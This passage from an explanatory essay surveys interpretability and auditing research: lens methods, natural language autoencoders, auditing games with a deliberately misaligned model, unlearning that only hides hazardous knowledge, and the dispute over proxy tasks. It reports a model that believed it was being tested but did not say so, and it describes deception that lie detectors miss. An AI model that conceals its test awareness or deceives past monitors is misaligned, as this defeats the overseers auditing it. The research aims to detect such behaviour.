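In practice the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor results. The J++ lens also calculates derivatives using layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique from the early saliency methods, and filters out words that appear spuriously in the readout.

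The J++ lens's developers scored it by whether it shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Suppose a model has to name the currency of the country where Kyoto is. If it works this out in two steps, a good lens should show "Japan" before the answer "yen" appears. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens shows such steps more reliably than the original J-lens or another improved version, the R-lens. They offered this as an early result, of the kind someone might share at a lab meeting.

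The test is closer to the tool's purpose than a reconstruction score would be, but it depends on knowing which steps the model takes. If the model has memorized that Kyoto goes with yen, a lens that displays "Japan" would score well for a plausible but unfaithful readout. The test also compares the J++ lens with two closely related methods, so it doesn't show how the lens would do against an ordinary probe.

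Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions, by measuring how much information the descriptions contained, such as a user's occupation when the context implied it. They also used the tool in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where it revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this. They checked these findings with other methods.

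Finally, they gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. DeepMind's team had objected to Anthropic's first auditing game because the human investigators received a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents. Some of the successful approaches therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search, which an agent without the data cannot do.

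Success at the task still doesn't prove that every description is faithful. The model that writes the descriptions might add inferences that the activations do not contain. Such a description could suggest a good line of inquiry to an auditor, but it would be dangerous to treat it as evidence of the audited model's reasoning.

The researchers who returned to single neurons also judge them by practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. Minder and colleagues found that narrow retraining leaves clear traces, which may be part of the reason the comparison works. In a second experiment, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to examine models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods seemed to have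 hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. This revealed a weakness in tests of hazardous knowledge, since a model that fails one may still have the knowledge.

### The dispute over proxy tasks

Some people criticized DeepMind's announcement because they thought the change was a mistake, others because they thought it came too late. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said he had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, which was why he had left it out of a 2021 list of research problems. He thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly, but he thought the outcome had been foreseeable. He wanted researchers to ask why one approach had dominated the field for so long and why they had deferred so much to its leading figures.

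The SAE results support part of this criticism, since simpler methods were already available. They are weaker evidence against studying a model's internals in general, because the methods that beat SAEs were often linear probes or the vector that repaired the Sonnet 4.5 test, which also use activations.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made the opposite objection, that choosing projects by their expected impact within a few years would steer people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin, he argued, could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. He saw a precedent in AI, where he thought early researchers had tried to understand thinking, but the rise of deep learning put that aim on hold in favour of scores that were easier to read. He added that DeepMind's new approach was more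 principled than much other work on AI safety.

Some commenters replied that most progress comes from modest, practical steps, and that people can substantially reduce the risks from AI without a deep theory of intelligence. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven the AI research that created those risks.

The DeepMind team conceded to Ngo that the most important discoveries might come from undirected work, and they disagreed among themselves about how much of it the field should do. But they believed that curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its value justifies, so the next researcher to join the field should probably do something more practical. They admitted that they found it hard to tell how crowded the ambitious approach was.

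The team also left room for curiosity in their own work. A researcher can explore freely for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then has to find an objective task on which the discovery makes a difference. They described the end of this period as a time to reconsider, and accepted longer periods for some kinds of research. Two weeks still seems short for the kind of discovery Ngo has in mind.

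Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which produced the Sonnet 4.5 result, works more loosely. According to the DeepMind team, Lindsey values objective tasks as a final check but finds them less helpful during the research and is wary of focusing on them too much. The team considered the group unusually successful at exploration and attributed this partly to good judgement about what to explore. The Sonnet 4.5 result is therefore the best example in favour of testing interpretability on practical problems, but it is weaker support for choosing the test first.

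### The case for complete understanding

Barez and colleagues count pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six orientations in the field. Ambitious interpretability aims for a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Nanda describes its traditional justification as the hope of ruling out deception in a model with certainty. An audit that succeeds in finding one problem cannot provide that certainty.

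DeepMind's team thinks such an account is still far out of reach. They think a clear structure drives most of a network's important behaviour, while a long tail of messier rules also affects performance. They are willing to work with the clear part and ignore or limit the rest. Partial tools may be enough to catch dangerous behaviour that needs the clear structure, but they could miss rare failures that depend on the messy rules.

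Supporters of the ambitious approach can also argue that the studies of 2025 tested the wrong thing. Cammarata contrasts running experiments on a network's own neurons and circuits with training a second network to extract a list of supposed features and studying that list. On this view, the second approach became popular because networks looked more tangled than they were, and the failures of SAEs are no reason to give up on the first. The evidence for interpretable neurons is recent and disputed, but the comparisons with baselines did test only particular tools, and a poor tool can fail on a network that a better one would explain.

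DeepMind's team had not ruled this out. They noted that larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones miss, which suggests that some apparent noise is structure nobody has found yet. They wanted ambitious work to continue as one approach among several, and said they would welcome a complicated method that demonstrably worked.

### Can researchers game a proxy task?

Goodhart's law applies to proxy tasks too, since they are also measures. The DeepMind team gave the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly thinks something like "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. The team advised researchers to keep looking for ways to do well on a task without making progress on the real goal, and to change the task when they find one.

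Critics found this advice insufficient because it leaves out how anyone would notice. The real goal usually concerns future models, which researchers cannot test yet, so they use a proxy. They can test a lie detector on new kinds of lies, but only kinds they have thought of and current models can tell. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

A related worry is that practical tasks will crowd out research aimed at understanding, even when they track the right goal. Tools that read activations take considerable resources to build, and under this standard they are judged against methods that only need prompts. Research that explains something new about a model but performs worse than a clever prompt may not continue. DeepMind's answer was that a proxy task can test understanding directly. Researchers who think they have explained a behaviour can predict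 what an intervention will do and then try it. This would protect work whose only product is an explanation, provided that the predictions are hard to get right without one. Wang and colleagues said their attack on the name-completion circuit did not meet that condition.

Auditing games may already be tracking their intended goal less closely. People investigating a real incident will often need to know what caused a behaviour they have already seen. When Karvonen, Ong and colleagues experimented on ordinary models, tools that had been useful in the games did not help answer that kind of question.
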